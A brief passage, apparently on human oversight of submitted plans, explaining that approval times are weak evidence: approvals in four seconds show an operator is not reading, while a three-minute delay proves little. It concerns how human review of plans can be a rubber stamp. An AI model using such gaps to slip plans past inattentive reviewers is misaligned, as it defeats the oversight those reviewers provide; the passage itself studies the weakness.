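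Approval times are easy to record but can be misread. An operator who regularly approves plans within four seconds, when each takes a minute to read, can't be reading them first. A three-minute delay is much weaker evidence that the operator did read the plan, because the operator may have spent that time on the phone about something else.
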